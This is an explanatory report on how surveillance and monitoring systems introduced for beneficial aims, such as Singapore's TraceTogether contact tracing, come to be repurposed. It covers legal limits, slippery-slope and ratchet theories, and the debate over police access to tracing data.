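# How monitoring built for beneficial purposes is later put to other uses

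## What repurposing means and how it can be studied

In 2020 Singapore's government introduced TraceTogether, a contact tracing system for Covid-19, and promised to use its data only to contain the virus. In January 2021 it disclosed that police had used the data in a murder investigation. The next month, a new law allowed police to use the data to investigate seven categories of serious crime, as Bloomberg reported in *Singapore Passes Law to Use Covid Tracing for Criminal Probes* (2021).

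Repurposing means using a monitoring system, its data or its legal basis for an end other than the one its sponsors gave when they introduced it. Monitoring is regular checking and reporting over time. It overlaps with surveillance, which Lyon (2022), in *Surveillance*, defines as "focused, systematic and routine attention to personal details" with the aim of influencing, managing, protecting or directing people. Lyon notes that people can regard surveillance as proper vigilance against attack, disease, crime or corruption, and the word took on much of its darker sense only from the middle of the twentieth century. Many monitoring systems begin with aims few would oppose, such as stopping an epidemic or finding abused children. People disagree about how often these systems end up serving other aims, and whether the appeal of the first aim helps to bring that about.

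### Function creep

Scholars mostly call the subject "function creep". Bert-Jaap Koops, a professor of regulation and technology at Tilburg University, found that hundreds of publications used the term every year but none had analysed it. His 2021 paper *The concept of function creep* defined it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable" change in the "proper activity" of a system that processes data.

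The rest of the definition depends on "proper activity", which means what a system is supposed to do, as opposed to everything it could do. A Utrecht course note, *function creep*, illustrates this with a hammer, whose function is to hit nails even though someone could also crush a skull with it. On this reading, a police officer who looks up a former partner in a database has abused the system without changing its proper activity. That activity changes when a new kind of search becomes part of the system's ordinary work. The course note also raises the awkward question of who decides what is proper, which Koops's wording leaves open.

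"Transformative" means that the system has become a different sort of thing, and "imperceptibly" means that each step looked like a little more of the same. A hospital register grows when it adds another hospital, but it becomes something else when it is used to answer queries from insurers, even if that change took less work. Koops describes this kind of change as one that looks linear but is non-linear. The word "creep" fits because, as Koops observes, it suggests slowness, invisibility and stealth.

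The change is "contestable" because nobody presented it as a transformation, so people who had reason to object, and were entitled to a say, never debated it. A contestable use can still be well worth having.

Koops separates function creep from ordinary innovation on the same ground. Systems gain new uses all the time, and most draw no complaint. In the summary of a talk on Tilburg University's *TILT seminar* page, he attributes the concern partly to the change itself and partly to a failure to acknowledge that it needs discussion. Open debate can therefore keep a change from counting as function creep. By that standard, the Singapore police's first request looks like function creep and the law of February 2021 does not, since lawmakers passed it in public and amid controversy. Anyone collecting evidence needs the wider term "repurposing", which covers both.

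Arif Kornweitz, who studies AI and humanitarian ethics, thinks it is a mistake to describe repurposing as function creep. In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, he argues that designers build face recognition and similar systems so that others can repurpose them, which makes expansion the systems' "modus operandi". In his view, calling this creep implies that the system had a clear boundary, that somebody controlled it, and that crossing the boundary was a malfunction. Whoever has the power to set the official purpose also determines what counts as a departure from it. Kornweitz adds that a new use can do harm while it is still hypothetical, because people who suspect that their records may reach a hostile party have to live with the suspicion. He doesn't think all creep is bad, however. In his account, researchers used function creep themselves when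 they took apart a medical risk-scoring system and found that it rated Black patients healthier than equally sick white patients.

He is right that general-purpose software has no natural boundary. But a design that allows new uses does not establish that the system has actually been put to any, and Koops's definition does not require creep to be rare. His objection is stronger against the hope that designers can foresee every misuse and build in a barrier against it, because such barriers will not last if buyers are paying for adaptability. A decade earlier, Prins (2011) had taken a middle position in *Function creep*, arguing that function creep is inherent in innovation but still a privacy risk, and that citizens can act as a check on it if governments are open enough to let them compare the interests at stake.

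### Four things that can change use

It helps to be exact about what someone repurposes, because a safeguard that works for one thing may do nothing for another.

- Stored data: police consult records that a health authority gathered for contact tracing.
- Equipment: the force that guards the Dutch border, Dekkers found, can now use against crime a smart camera system first designed for enforcing migration law.
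- Legal powers: Sweden's government justified a wide power of preventive surveillance in 2007 by pointing to a 1970s law that covered only a few foreigners under deportation orders.
- Software pointed at a new target: Carrigan (2015), in *the irresistible temptation for algorithmic function creep*, quotes the media scholar Mark Andrejevic on how tools that predict which customers will switch phone company can also search for terrorists.

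Deleting records protects the people in them, but a camera network that is still running will collect new records the next day. Repealing a law does not remove the cameras installed under it. Software is probably the hardest to control, because an operator can use it to monitor a new group without buying anything or asking a legislature.

### Limits on new uses, and how they weaken

The main legal limit on repurposing is purpose limitation. *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021) describes the rule's two parts in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. Purpose specification requires the collector to name "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" at the outset, and compatible use forbids anyone from later processing the data in a way that is incompatible with those purposes.

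A new purpose can differ from the original one without being incompatible with it. The new use is allowed if its purpose is close enough to the original, if the person consents, or if it is for scientific research. In February, the Council of the EU (2026), which represents member state governments, circulated a draft restating that research and statistics count as compatible without a case-by-case check, provided that safeguards apply. The governments settled their position on amending the GDPR in October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). That position would also streamline the use of data for training AI, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, and now goes to negotiation with the European Parliament.

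Exceptions for the state are wider still. Kornweitz points out that police and intelligence agencies have broad mandates that let them override purpose limitation in the name of security. India's data protection law also favours the state. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a company there that wants to train AI on its existing customer data, beyond what customers agreed to, must get fresh consent, anonymise the data or give up the idea. Yet the law waives consent for state functions in the interest of security, for epidemics, and for disasters and public order. Governments introduce monitoring on much the same grounds, so the limits on reuse are weakest for the kind of monitoring this report examines.

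A monitoring power can also change while its purpose stays the same. The legal scholar Markus Naarttijärvi, in Verfassungsblog's *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (2022), calls one version of this a safeguard rollback. Lawmakers accept a power because it comes with strict limits, then loosen those limits after concluding that they make the power less effective. The amendments tend to be technical and attract little notice. Naarttijärvi describes three ways surveillance can change: in its safeguards, in its scope (how many people and matters it covers), and in its depth (how detailed a picture it gives of any one person). Depth can increase without anyone deciding to increase it, as happened when communications records that once showed the numbers a landline had called came to show the minute-by-minute position of a mobile phone.

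*Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) describes a related drift, in which a system keeps its overall role but shifts increasingly towards one of its functions. A study that counts only new purposes will miss both this drift and the rollback.

Two other limits often come up in debates about monitoring. A sunset clause ends a legal power on a set date unless lawmakers renew it, but does not by itself affect data already stored. The other limit is technical and concerns where records are kept. A centralised design stores them on an authority's servers, while a decentralised design leaves them on users' own devices. An agency can hand over only the data it holds. Singapore's government held the data that TraceTogether users had submitted, and the junior minister Desmond Tan (2021), in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*,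 confirmed that the police's general power to obtain any data for criminal investigations covered this data.

Design alone cannot prevent repurposing, though. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) proposes an identity system for AI agents in China that splits the knowledge needed to identify an agent's owner between separate parties. But it acknowledges that an authority allowed to trace owners for serious crimes may in time trace them for minor infractions or civil disputes, and that no protocol can prevent this if the law expands.

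### Two claims that are hard to test

The common worry about beneficial monitoring combines two claims. The first is that a compelling initial use makes monitoring seem normal, so people object less to the next step. The second is that governments or companies then repurpose that monitoring.

Backman and Hansen Löfstrand studied private security officers who wear body cameras in public spaces in Sweden, a country that long considered public video surveillance unthinkable. Using interviews and policy documents, they apply function creep to explain how new uses developed and a theory called the "normalisation of the exceptional" to explain why. Flyghed, who originated the theory, had a single exceptional event in mind, but Backman and Hansen Löfstrand argue that a series of crimes, political responses and public discourse can have the same effect.

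People may grow fully used to a monitoring system that never acquires a second use, and a second use may arrive before anyone has had time to get used to the system. According to Must Share News' *Police Asked For TraceTogether Data To Solve Punggol Field Murder*, the Singapore police made their request in May 2020, when the system was at most a few months old. A general police power that already existed is enough to explain that request without habituation.

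Frequent citation is poor evidence that repurposing occurs frequently, yet writers often treat the pattern as settled. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* calls it "well-documented" and cites Koops's article among its authorities. But Koops analysed a concept, and he opened by correcting the description of function creep as "well-known" to "well-referenced". Better evidence is scarce for three reasons.

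One problem is selection. Singapore's case is famous because the government broke a promise. The research group Top10VPN counted 120 contact tracing apps in 71 countries in October 2020, according to The Edge Singapore. We can't estimate how often such apps are repurposed from one notorious case without knowing what became of the rest, and systems that keep to their purpose get less news coverage. BloombergQuint's *Singapore Used Contact Tracing Data in Case Involving Murder* mentioned Australia's tracing data only because a Singaporean opposition lawmaker cited Australia as a country that had ruled out police use. We also can't assume that the unreported apps kept to their purpose. Nineteen of the 120 had no privacy policy, so outsiders have no written promise to check them against.

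Secrecy has the opposite effect from selection and makes repurposing look rarer than it is. The Singapore request became public some eight months after police made it, once a member of parliament had asked whether they could use the data. If nobody asks and no law requires a count, a second use may never become public. In a collection prefaced by Straub (2023), Ralf Poscher and Michael Kilchling make this complaint in the title of their essay, declaring it high time for empirically based monitoring of state surveillance. There is no reason to expect the error from secrecy to cancel out the one from selection, which makes repurposing look more common than it is.

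Another difficulty is that the second use might have happened without the first. In Sweden, electronic surveillance powers grew after the attacks of 11 September 2001, with terrorism a constant background concern. Camera surveillance of public places grew too, but Verfassungsblog's *The ‘Ketchup Effect’* (2021) traces it to a later period and somewhat different concerns. Someone who compared only the Sweden of 2000 with that of 2020 would wrongly attribute both to the attacks. The difficulty is more serious for software than for records. A police force that wants pattern-finding software can buy its own, so an earlier commercial use may have made little difference. But it cannot go back and record where people were last spring, so it can have those records only if somebody was already collecting them.

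No single kind of evidence avoids all of these problems. Theory can establish that one step may lead to another, and under what conditions. Political scientists summarising their model in the University at Buffalo's *The Slippery Slope* say that such dynamics "can happen", and the legal scholar Eugene Volokh's *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* classifies the ways they could. Neither shows how often they do. Case reports prove that a second use took place and give the order of events, but they are fully subject to the selection problem. Court records are usually more reliable on detail, because each side can challenge the other's account, but they cover only what somebody chose to litigate. A laboratory test shows what an operator could make a tool do, even if no operator has done so.

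Official counts and search logs come closest to showing how often monitoring is repurposed, but they include only what officials recorded and the reasons they chose to enter. Surveys and experiments can test the claim about normalisation by measuring whether people accept more monitoring after living with some, but the results are weak evidence of what a ministry will do with its database. Interviews show how the people involved understand a change but seldom establish what caused it. The best evidence for the counterfactual comes from comparing systems with similar aims, some of which kept to their purpose and some of which did not. There are few good pairs, and the countries they come from tend to differ in several ways.

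## Theory: why one accepted use makes the next one easier

*The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, an article by Volokh, considers someone who likes a proposal, A, but strongly opposes a further measure, B, and wonders whether supporting A will help other people bring B about. The article counts this as a slippery slope whenever A materially raises the probability of B, even if anyone can see the difference between the two. That difference does little to prevent B if most voters would rather allow both.

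### The street camera example

Volokh's main illustration is a plan to put video cameras on street lamps to deter and solve street crime. Under plan A, the police reuse the tapes every day and run no face recognition software. Plan B adds face recognition and a permanent archive. Volokh supposes that if cost didn't matter, 20% of voters would oppose any cameras, 20% would want A but not B, and 60% would want B but accept A if they couldn't get B. He then assumes that 30% of the people who like cameras, in either form, would vote against them as too expensive.

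| Voters | Share | Cameras alone | Full system from scratch | Full system once cameras are up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Want no cameras | 20% | No | No | No |
| Want limited cameras, accept the cost | 14% | Yes | No | No |
| Want limited cameras, object to the cost | 6% | No | No | No |
| Want the full system, accept the cost | 42% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Want the full system, object to the cost | 18% | No | No | Yes |
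| Total in favour | | 56% | 42% | 60% |

A proposal for cameras alone passes with 56% of the vote. The full system of cameras with face recognition would have failed with 42% if someone had proposed it at the outset. A few years later, the cameras are already installed, so their cost is no longer an objection, and a proposal to add face recognition passes with 60%.

The 18% who wanted the full system but didn't want to pay for it decide the outcome. Once the city has paid for cameras, they want as much surveillance as they can get for the money, even though nobody has changed their mind about privacy. The 14% who voted for cameras without face recognition have the most to regret, because the cameras would have failed without their votes. The city can't easily take the cameras down, because that would need the votes of the same 18%, who no longer see any saving in it.

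In a different hypothetical city, 30% want no cameras, 40% want cameras without face recognition, and 30% want cameras with face recognition. The moderates join the enthusiasts to install cameras, then join the opponents to keep face recognition out. They win both votes with 70%, so accepting cameras does not lead to face recognition.

Preferences in that second city are "single-peaked", which means that people at either extreme prefer the compromise to the opposite extreme. Neither extreme has a majority, and Volokh assumes that installing the cameras changes nobody's attitude. Under those conditions moderates can safely vote for what they want. Voting for the compromise becomes risky when some voters rank it last, as the 18% do in the first city, and there are enough of them to carry the second vote. Volokh calls these voters' preferences "multi-peaked". He requires 55% of voters for the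 second vote because legislatures have built-in brakes on change.

The share of camera supporters who object to the cost also has to fall within a certain range. With the first city's groups and the 55% threshold unchanged, the full system passes at the first attempt if that share is below about 8%, and even the limited cameras fail if it is above about 31%. The city would refuse the full system in a single vote but adopt it in two only if the share is between those figures.

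In the first city of Volokh's example, 60% of voters wanted face recognition in principle from the start, and some of them opposed it only because of the price. The example is therefore narrower than people who cite it against monitoring tend to assume. Anyone applying the model to a real system needs to show that the further use already had support and that cost was the obstacle. Volokh offers no full case studies because he thinks causation is generally too hard to establish.

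An accepted use can make the next one easier in ways other than saving money. Volokh advises asking what information, tools, experience and legal powers a measure would give the government, and what each would make easier. If the legislature later bans guns, police can use a gun register to find which homes to search. The register may also give them probable cause for a warrant, whereas searching every house would be unconstitutional. Volokh quotes the privacy scholar Peter Swire's point that once a government has paid for a database, further uses may be worthwhile that would never have justified building it. Swire's example is the US Social Security number, which the government introduced with an assurance that it would not become a national identity number. Similarly, in 2011 an English judge ordered the internet provider BT to block Newzbin2, a piracy site, with a filter that BT already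 had for child abuse images.

### Attitudes, enforcement and experience

Other slippery slopes depend on people changing their minds. Most of us have no worked-out view of how far police searches should go, and little time to form one, so it is reasonable to treat a practice being legal as some evidence that it is acceptable. Volokh calls this the "is-ought heuristic". In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the US Supreme Court ruled that police did not need a warrant to obtain the numbers a person had dialled. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress considered letting the government track email addresses and web visits in a similar way. Both sides argued about how closely this resembled tracking phone numbers, and few people asked whether the 1979 decision had been right.

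People may also remember a broader permission than the Supreme Court gave. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes* explains that the Court relied partly on callers knowing that phone companies recorded the numbers they dialled for billing and similar purposes. That reason did not apply to the internet, and by 2001 it had dropped out of the debate. The same could happen with red-light cameras. Some people will conclude that the government may photograph drivers who break traffic law, and others that it may record whatever anyone does in public. Supporters of citywide cameras can later appeal to the broader reading.

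Some evidence suggests that laws influence opinion in this way. Volokh cites a survey in which support for racial preferences in federal contracting rose from 43% to 57% when interviewers told people that Congress had enacted them. This suggests that people approve more of a measure when they believe it is already law. A slippery slope also requires them to extend that approval to a different measure. This is harder to establish, and later surveys of attitudes to monitoring provide more direct evidence on it. Volokh expects the effect to be strongest where people have no firm views, trust the institution that made the decision, and find the question complicated. People usually do find surveillance technology complicated, but their trust in lawmakers varies a good deal.

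Enforcement can also create a slippery slope. Volokh imagines a country where marijuana is legal and any change in the law needs 55% of the vote. A strictly enforced ban would get only 50%, but a leniently enforced one gets 60% and passes. People then flout it. A fifth of voters would have preferred no ban, but they dislike open contempt for the law even more. With their support, strict enforcement now gets 60%. Repeal would get only 50%, so the strict ban stays.

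Volokh had overlooked this mechanism in his own writing on surveillance. In 2001 he defended red-light cameras that photographed the driver as well as the number plate. Readers pointed out that drivers could hide their faces with floppy hats and large sunglasses, and that lawmakers would then be pressed to fine the car's owner no matter who was driving. Volokh didn't mind that outcome, but he acknowledged that he should have warned readers who might object to it. The same pressure may explain some of the safeguard rollbacks that Naarttijärvi describes, since strict limits can make a monitoring power easier to evade, and evasion then becomes a reason to loosen the limits.

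A government also learns from running a small programme. In Volokh's example, a trial of school vouchers limited to pupils at failing schools may persuade voters who liked the idea but doubted that officials could run it, and a general scheme then becomes easier to pass. A bad trial would have the opposite effect.

Volokh accepts that other first steps can also backfire. Gun registration, for instance, might energise gun-rights groups and make confiscation less likely. He lists six ways registration could lead to confiscation and finds only two fairly plausible: it would make confiscation cheaper, and it would remove a legal obstacle to searching homes. A change in people's attitudes to gun ownership is among the other four. Opponents of monitoring often put habituation first, but Volokh puts more weight on practical costs in the case he works through most fully.

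### Privacy nicks

Woodrow Hartzog, Evan Selinger and Johanna Gunawan, who study privacy law and technology, give habituation a much larger role. They define a "privacy nick" as a use of technology that lets others know more about people, or use more information about them, but carries little risk of immediate harm. Examples include doorbell cameras and a grocery shop that recognises its customers' faces. They contrast nicks with "chops", which carry a serious and immediate risk, as when a stalker identifies someone with a face-search app. They think lawmakers and courts have a mixed record on chops and almost completely ignore nicks.

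They think this neglect weakens the law because much of American privacy law depends on what people expect. *Surveillance Normalization* (Sundquist, 2023) explains that, under the test that grew out of *Katz v. United States* (1967), the constitutional protection against searches applies when a person expects privacy and society is prepared to regard that expectation as reasonable. People who get used to a nick expect a little less privacy, and a judge deciding the next case starts from that lower expectation. The protection can eventually stop covering an intrusion it would once have covered, even though no legislature or court decided to relax the rule.

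Hartzog and his co-authors argue that two further legal habits make this worse. Courts look for harm to a particular person and tend to overlook the combined effect of many small intrusions. They are also quick to treat someone who uses a device as having consented to whatever it records. The three scholars add that following a person used to take officers many hours, and people relied on that labor, rather than a law, to protect them. When technology removes the labor, legislators may not notice that the protection has gone and needs replacing.

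Sundquist applies the idea of normalisation to the Covid-19 pandemic. He argues that people who got used to health monitoring may come to accept government surveillance in general, and that racial minorities, whom police already watch more closely, would suffer most. He draws on psychological studies, but his conclusion about the pandemic is a prediction.

The legal scholar Orin Kerr has described courts doing the reverse. When a new tool greatly expands police power, he argues, judges tighten the rules to restore the earlier balance. Both accounts can be true if judges react to large, sudden changes and miss gradual ones. But then we need a way to tell these changes apart before courts respond. Otherwise it is too easy to call a change large whenever a court steps in and gradual whenever it doesn't.

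People may also have grown calmer about security cameras because they found that most cameras did them less harm than they had feared, which looks the same as resignation from the outside.

The argument is strongest where a legal test depends directly on social expectations. Habituation has less effect on purpose limitation, though expectations can still affect whether a new use is judged compatible with the old one. Hartzog and his colleagues favour banning some tools and practices outright, so that protection no longer depends on how much people will tolerate.

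### The ratchet and its critics

Small extensions of monitoring accumulate slowly, but emergencies can expand it within weeks. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that the US federal government grew in the twentieth century mainly through the First World War, the Great Depression and the Second World War. According to Econlib's summary, the government lost much of its added power after each crisis, but its power never returned to its earlier level. Higgs divides an episode into five stages: normality, expansion, maturity, retrenchment and a new normality at a higher level, from which the next emergency begins. According to Econlib, US surveillance after September 2001 followed the same pattern.

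The spread of monitoring to new uses is a ratchet only if something makes it harder to reverse than to extend. *The policy ratchet and US civil liberties* (Quiggin, 2010) describes a position that is stable at any given moment but that a moderate push can move in only one direction. Quiggin added that he had not yet seen a fully satisfactory analysis of how policy comes to behave this way.

Mercatus Center's *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism* sets out Higgs's view that opportunists inside and outside government drive each phase of the process. Some economists had looked for a lasting rise in public spending after particular crises and found none. Higgs replied in History News Network's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect* (2008) that emergencies also change institutions and ideas. The Second World War, for example, gave a generation of American officials contacts, beliefs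 and a taste for power that shaped foreign policy for decades. This account is plausible, but Higgs himself says that no econometrician could extract such a legacy from statistics, so his thesis is hard to confirm or refute with numbers.

In *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003), the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule reject the ratchet theory. They argue that it lacks a mechanism that would let powers grow but stop them from shrinking, and they ask why rational people would agree to emergency measures that were sure to become permanent. They think long-term changes in technology and population explain the growth of executive power better than a series of emergencies does. They also accuse believers in the ratchet of ignoring opposite trends, such as the growth of individual rights.

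Abraham Lincoln made a similar point during the Civil War, in a passage that the Washington Examiner's *Executive Action* quotes. He did not believe that wartime arrests would make Americans lose habeas corpus permanently, just as a man who took emetics while ill would not keep taking them once he was well.

The sceptics accept that executives gain authority in emergencies, and Vermeule (2008) says they usually do. He compares the power transferred with what a legislature would grant if it rationally revised its view of the risk as evidence came in.

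Austen Givens, then a doctoral student in political economy, gives the strongest answer to the complaint about mechanism in *The NSA Surveillance Controversy* (2013). He imagines a politician who gets an anti-terrorism law repealed a week before an attack. The politician's career is over, even if the repeal had nothing to do with the attack. Leaving a useless law in place carries no comparable risk. This mechanism requires only that politicians care about their jobs, not that they panic or act irrationally. It is most convincing for powers meant to counter a frightening threat, and less so for an obscure database that nobody would be blamed for closing.

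Replying to another critic in *Emergencies and Political Change*, Posner and Vermeule (2004) consider whether lasting change is bad at all. They credit the Civil War with emancipation, the Depression with Social Security, and the Second World War with women's large-scale entry into the workforce. On this view, a critic must show that a monitoring system that outlived its emergency does more harm than good, not just that it survived.

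### What should happen when the crisis ends

Both sides expect powers to grow during an emergency, so the evidence that could show which is right comes afterwards. If Higgs is right, powers should fall only part of the way back to their earlier level, even after the danger has clearly passed, and agencies that expanded should find new work for their staff and systems. If Posner and Vermeule are right, most emergency powers should recede with the threat. Those that remain should have a current justification, or belong to a trend that also appears in places that had no emergency.

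The American record after 2001 offers evidence both for and against the ratchet. Courts began to strike down the government's detention practices within five years, according to the Washington Examiner. Surveillance powers lasted longer. Givens notes that Republican and Democratic administrations both renewed parts of the Patriot Act, the main anti-terrorism law of 2001, that had been due to expire. The number of national security letters, which the FBI uses to demand records without a judge's approval, rose from about 8,000 in 2000 to 56,000 in 2004. Congress eventually reversed some of this expansion, though slowly, by ending the bulk collection of phone records in 2015 and letting the provision behind it lapse in 2020.

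Terrorism is a poor test of the ratchet explanation because nobody can say when the emergency ended. Lawmakers who renew a power may be acting from habit, from fear of blame, or because the threat is real and the power works. Givens lists effectiveness first among the reasons such laws last, and he doesn't try to settle whether the ratchet explains them. An epidemic is a better test because officials can measure its decline.

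It would also help to track separately whether the data and equipment, the laws, and public acceptance survive. If low cost drives repurposing, new uses should appear wherever data and equipment remain, even after the emergency law has expired. If fear of blame drives it, laws should stay in force even when officials have stopped using them. If habituation matters most, people should object less to the next system even when the government has completely dismantled the last one. If a country deleted the records, removed the equipment and saw no further reuse, that would be evidence for cost over habituation.

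### The case for reuse

The second use of monitoring data would often do a great deal of good, although theories of slopes and ratchets are mostly written from the viewpoint of someone who fears it. The second use is easier to accept because the government has already paid to collect the data and the people in the records have already given up some privacy, and these are also arguments in its favor. If one search could identify a murderer, or find everyone who had received a contaminated medicine, it could save a life at little extra expense.

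An official who refuses that search may also harm people, such as the murderer's next victim or a patient who never gets a warning. We rarely hear about these harms because nobody finds out what the unopened records would have shown. People harmed by a search can sometimes discover it and complain, so public debate probably underestimates the harm from refusing.

Refusal may not even protect privacy very well. Police who can't consult existing records might question more neighbours, seize more phones or build a system of their own. They would then scrutinise more people to learn the same thing.

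Posner and Vermeule (2007), in *Terror in the Balance*, argue that governments should use any legal instrument that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports. If that is right, the purpose the data was first collected for has no special authority. There is also a democratic argument, since 60% of voters in Volokh's first city want face recognition in principle, and someone who keeps it expensive in order to stop them is helping a minority get its way.

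Fear of reuse can also prevent useful systems from being built. Volokh calls this the "slippery slope inefficiency". If the 14% who wanted only limited cameras vote no as a precaution, support drops from 56% to 42%, and the city does not get a system that might have reduced crime. He writes that a first step is often "a risk that we need to take", and points out that we accept police departments even though in some places the police have become the basis of a police state.

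These are good arguments, but the phrase "little extra cost" leaves out harms that fall outside the searching agency's budget. If people learn that police can read contact tracing data, some may stop supplying it, and the health authority then finds fewer infections. Any resulting deaths should be counted too. Reuse is therefore easiest to defend when the original system doesn't depend on voluntary cooperation and police are investigating a specific and very serious crime.

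Low cost also doesn't help officials decide where to stop. They may approve searches for murder cases, then robbery, then fraud. Each new search costs about as little as the one before, but the benefit gets smaller. An official who decides case by case may never reach a use that looks clearly worse than the last one approved. This is a reason to settle the permitted uses in public before a hard case arrives, but not to refuse all reuse.

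Volokh suggests several ways to have the first measure without the second. A constitutional right that rules out the second lets people vote for the first with less fear, so a limit on government can make moderate regulation easier to pass. Lawmakers can also compromise, for example by authorising red-light cameras in a law that expressly forbids fining the owner for someone else's driving. A later legislature could undo the compromise, though the promise would carry some moral and political weight.

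Givens recommends sunset clauses, because letting a power lapse takes far less political effort than repealing it. But a new law could bring cameras that are already installed back into use at almost no cost. To guard against this, Volokh suggests in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Slippery Slope June* that a government can deliberately make the second step expensive, for instance by buying cameras that are incompatible with the technology that step would need.

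## Pandemic case reports: contact tracing data put to other uses

In the spring of 2020, a group of mostly European academics tried to build a contact tracing system that could not be used for anything else. In *Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing*, Troncoso, Payer and colleagues (2020) described a central server that would never receive contact records, so nobody could subpoena them from it. Google and Apple soon built a similar design into their phones. Singapore and Australia chose apps that kept more data, and several places also ran check-in systems that recorded who had visited which restaurant.

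### Who can decode the records

Both kinds of Bluetooth app work without GPS. Each phone broadcasts a short code that changes every few minutes and records the codes from nearby phones. The two designs differ in who creates the codes and who can link them to people.

TraceTogether used a centralised protocol called BlueTrace, which works as follows:

1. The user registers a phone number, and the health authority's server assigns a permanent identifier.
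2. The server uses a secret key to make temporary codes from that identifier and sends them to the phone, which broadcasts them.
3. The phone stores the codes it receives from other phones. TraceTogether kept them for 25 days.
4. A user who tests positive uploads the codes received from other people. The server decodes them, and contact tracers call the people they belong to.

The Google and Apple design reverses the last step, as Google's *Exposure Notification Cryptography Specification* (2020) sets out:

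1. The phone generates a new random key every day. No server issues it.
2. The phone derives short-lived codes from that key and broadcasts them.
3. It stores the codes it receives from others, and keeps its own daily keys for 14 days.
4. A user who tests positive uploads only their own recent keys. The server distributes these to every participating phone, and each phone works out the 144 codes that a day's key could have produced and looks for them in its own records.

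An authority running the centralised system could therefore hand over the register of users, the key, and the contact histories it receives from everyone who tests positive. NLnet, a Dutch foundation that reviewed BlueTrace, doubted that any health authority could protect such a database and its keys well enough. Troncoso and colleagues warned that as more infected people upload their histories, the server can piece together who met whom and when, and that anyone with access to the keys could identify people from codes recorded in the past.

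In the decentralised system, the server holds random keys from people who tested positive, without their names or contacts. Police who seized one phone would find codes they could not attribute to anyone, so they could not use it to identify the people its owner had met. If they seized two phones, they could probably check whether the owners had met by comparing the keys on one with the codes on the other.

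Singapore's ministers often pointed out, correctly, that TraceTogether data stayed on the user's phone until a positive test. But the government held the means of decoding it, which matters more than where the data is stored. Balakrishnan (2021) explained in *TraceTogether Programme Data Deregistration* that once the government deleted a user's registration details, nobody could decrypt the codes that user had exchanged with other devices.

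Health ministries had a reason to want this ability, since in the decentralised design the authority learns nothing about an exposed person unless that person gets in touch. Singapore's app gave human tracers a preliminary list of people to quarantine. According to MDDI's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021), a notice from the country's digital ministry, TraceTogether and other digital tools had cut the average time for tracing from four days to less than one and a half by February 2021. Singapore had considered the Google and Apple system but dropped it as unsuited to local conditions, according to an interviewer in MFA's *Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Skype Interview* (2020).

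Check-in systems are simpler than Bluetooth tracing, which records that two devices were close together. When a visitor scans a code at the door, a check-in system records a name or phone number, the place and the time. These records are more useful to detectives because they provide a list of possible witnesses.

### Singapore: the request came before the strongest promise

Singapore launched TraceTogether on 20 March 2020 as a voluntary app. Its website stated that the data would be used only for contact tracing, according to the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2021). On the night of 10 May, someone fatally stabbed a 38-year-old man who was jogging at Punggol Field. Police requested and got access to TraceTogether data, as Must Share News reported, and arrested a suspect on 16 May. The data had not helped them because the suspect had never installed the app, as junior minister Tan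 later told Parliament (*COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*, 2021).

The firmest assurances came after that request. On 5 June Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of the programme, told Parliament, "This data is only used for contact tracing." In the same statement (Balakrishnan 2020, *TraceTogether Programme*), he appealed for more people to download the app, which then had 1.5 million users. Three days later he told a press conference that the data was "purely for contact tracing, period".

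Balakrishnan said he had forgotten about the Criminal Procedure Code. Section 20 lets police order anyone to produce data for a criminal investigation, and TraceTogether was not exempt. According to Mothership (2021), a Singaporean news site, he learned this only in late October 2020, after a member of the public asked him whether police could use the data in murder cases. His staff checked and told him that the code applied and that police had already made one request. He then spent several weeks discussing with cabinet colleagues whether to exempt the data.

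During those weeks the government was pressing people to join, having made a take-up of at least 70% a condition for the next stage of reopening. Pritam Singh, the leader of the opposition, told Parliament that sign-ups were at around 50% in early December and reportedly reached 70% on 21 December (Singh (2021), *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures)(Amendment) Bill on Investigatory Exceptions to TraceTogether*). The fastest growth in Singh's figures came while the minister knew that his own assurance was wrong but the public did not.

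In early December 2020, a government MP filed a question about police use of the data, and Tan answered it on 4 January 2021. Singh told Parliament that some Singaporeans suspected the government of holding back the news until take-up reached 70%, while others thought it had been careless but not dishonest. The dates are consistent with both views. Balakrishnan said his internal review had begun about a month before the question arrived and that he would have corrected the record in any case.

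The disclosure led to a narrower police power. At first ministers said only that police would restrict themselves to "very serious offences". K Shanmugam, the law and home affairs minister, acknowledged that the legislation contained no such requirement and that it rested on police discretion, as Malay Mail (2021) reported. After a public outcry the government drafted a law, and Parliament passed it on 2 February. The law overrode the general police power and limited criminal investigators to seven categories:

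- weapons and explosives offences
- terrorism
- causing or concealing a death, or inflicting life-threatening injuries
- drug offences that carry the death penalty
- escape from custody by someone likely to cause imminent harm
- kidnapping
- rape and other serious sexual assault

An official who used the data for anything else faced a fine of up to S$20,000, two years in prison, or both. Tan added that an officer of at least inspector rank would have to make each request and that the Criminal Investigation Department would have to approve it.

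### The argument over access

Shanmugam asked Parliament to imagine a murder in which police chose not to look at relevant information on a TraceTogether token, and said the victim's family would hardly accept that. Balakrishnan gave the example of a kidnapped child whose parents find the token and beg police to unlock it. He also pointed out in *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data* (Balakrishnan, 2021) that police can already obtain bank and phone records, which are sensitive too.

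The comparison with bank records is weaker than it looks because people need a bank account whether or not police can read the statements, but they can leave a tracing app switched off. Singh doubted that the data would add much to evidence from cameras, phone forensics and witnesses, and said that convenience for police might not justify risking trust during an epidemic. The Singaporean lawyer Jonathan Kok told Tarabay (2021), in *Countries vowed to restrict use of COVID-19 data*, that a record of who was near whom is circumstantial evidence at best.

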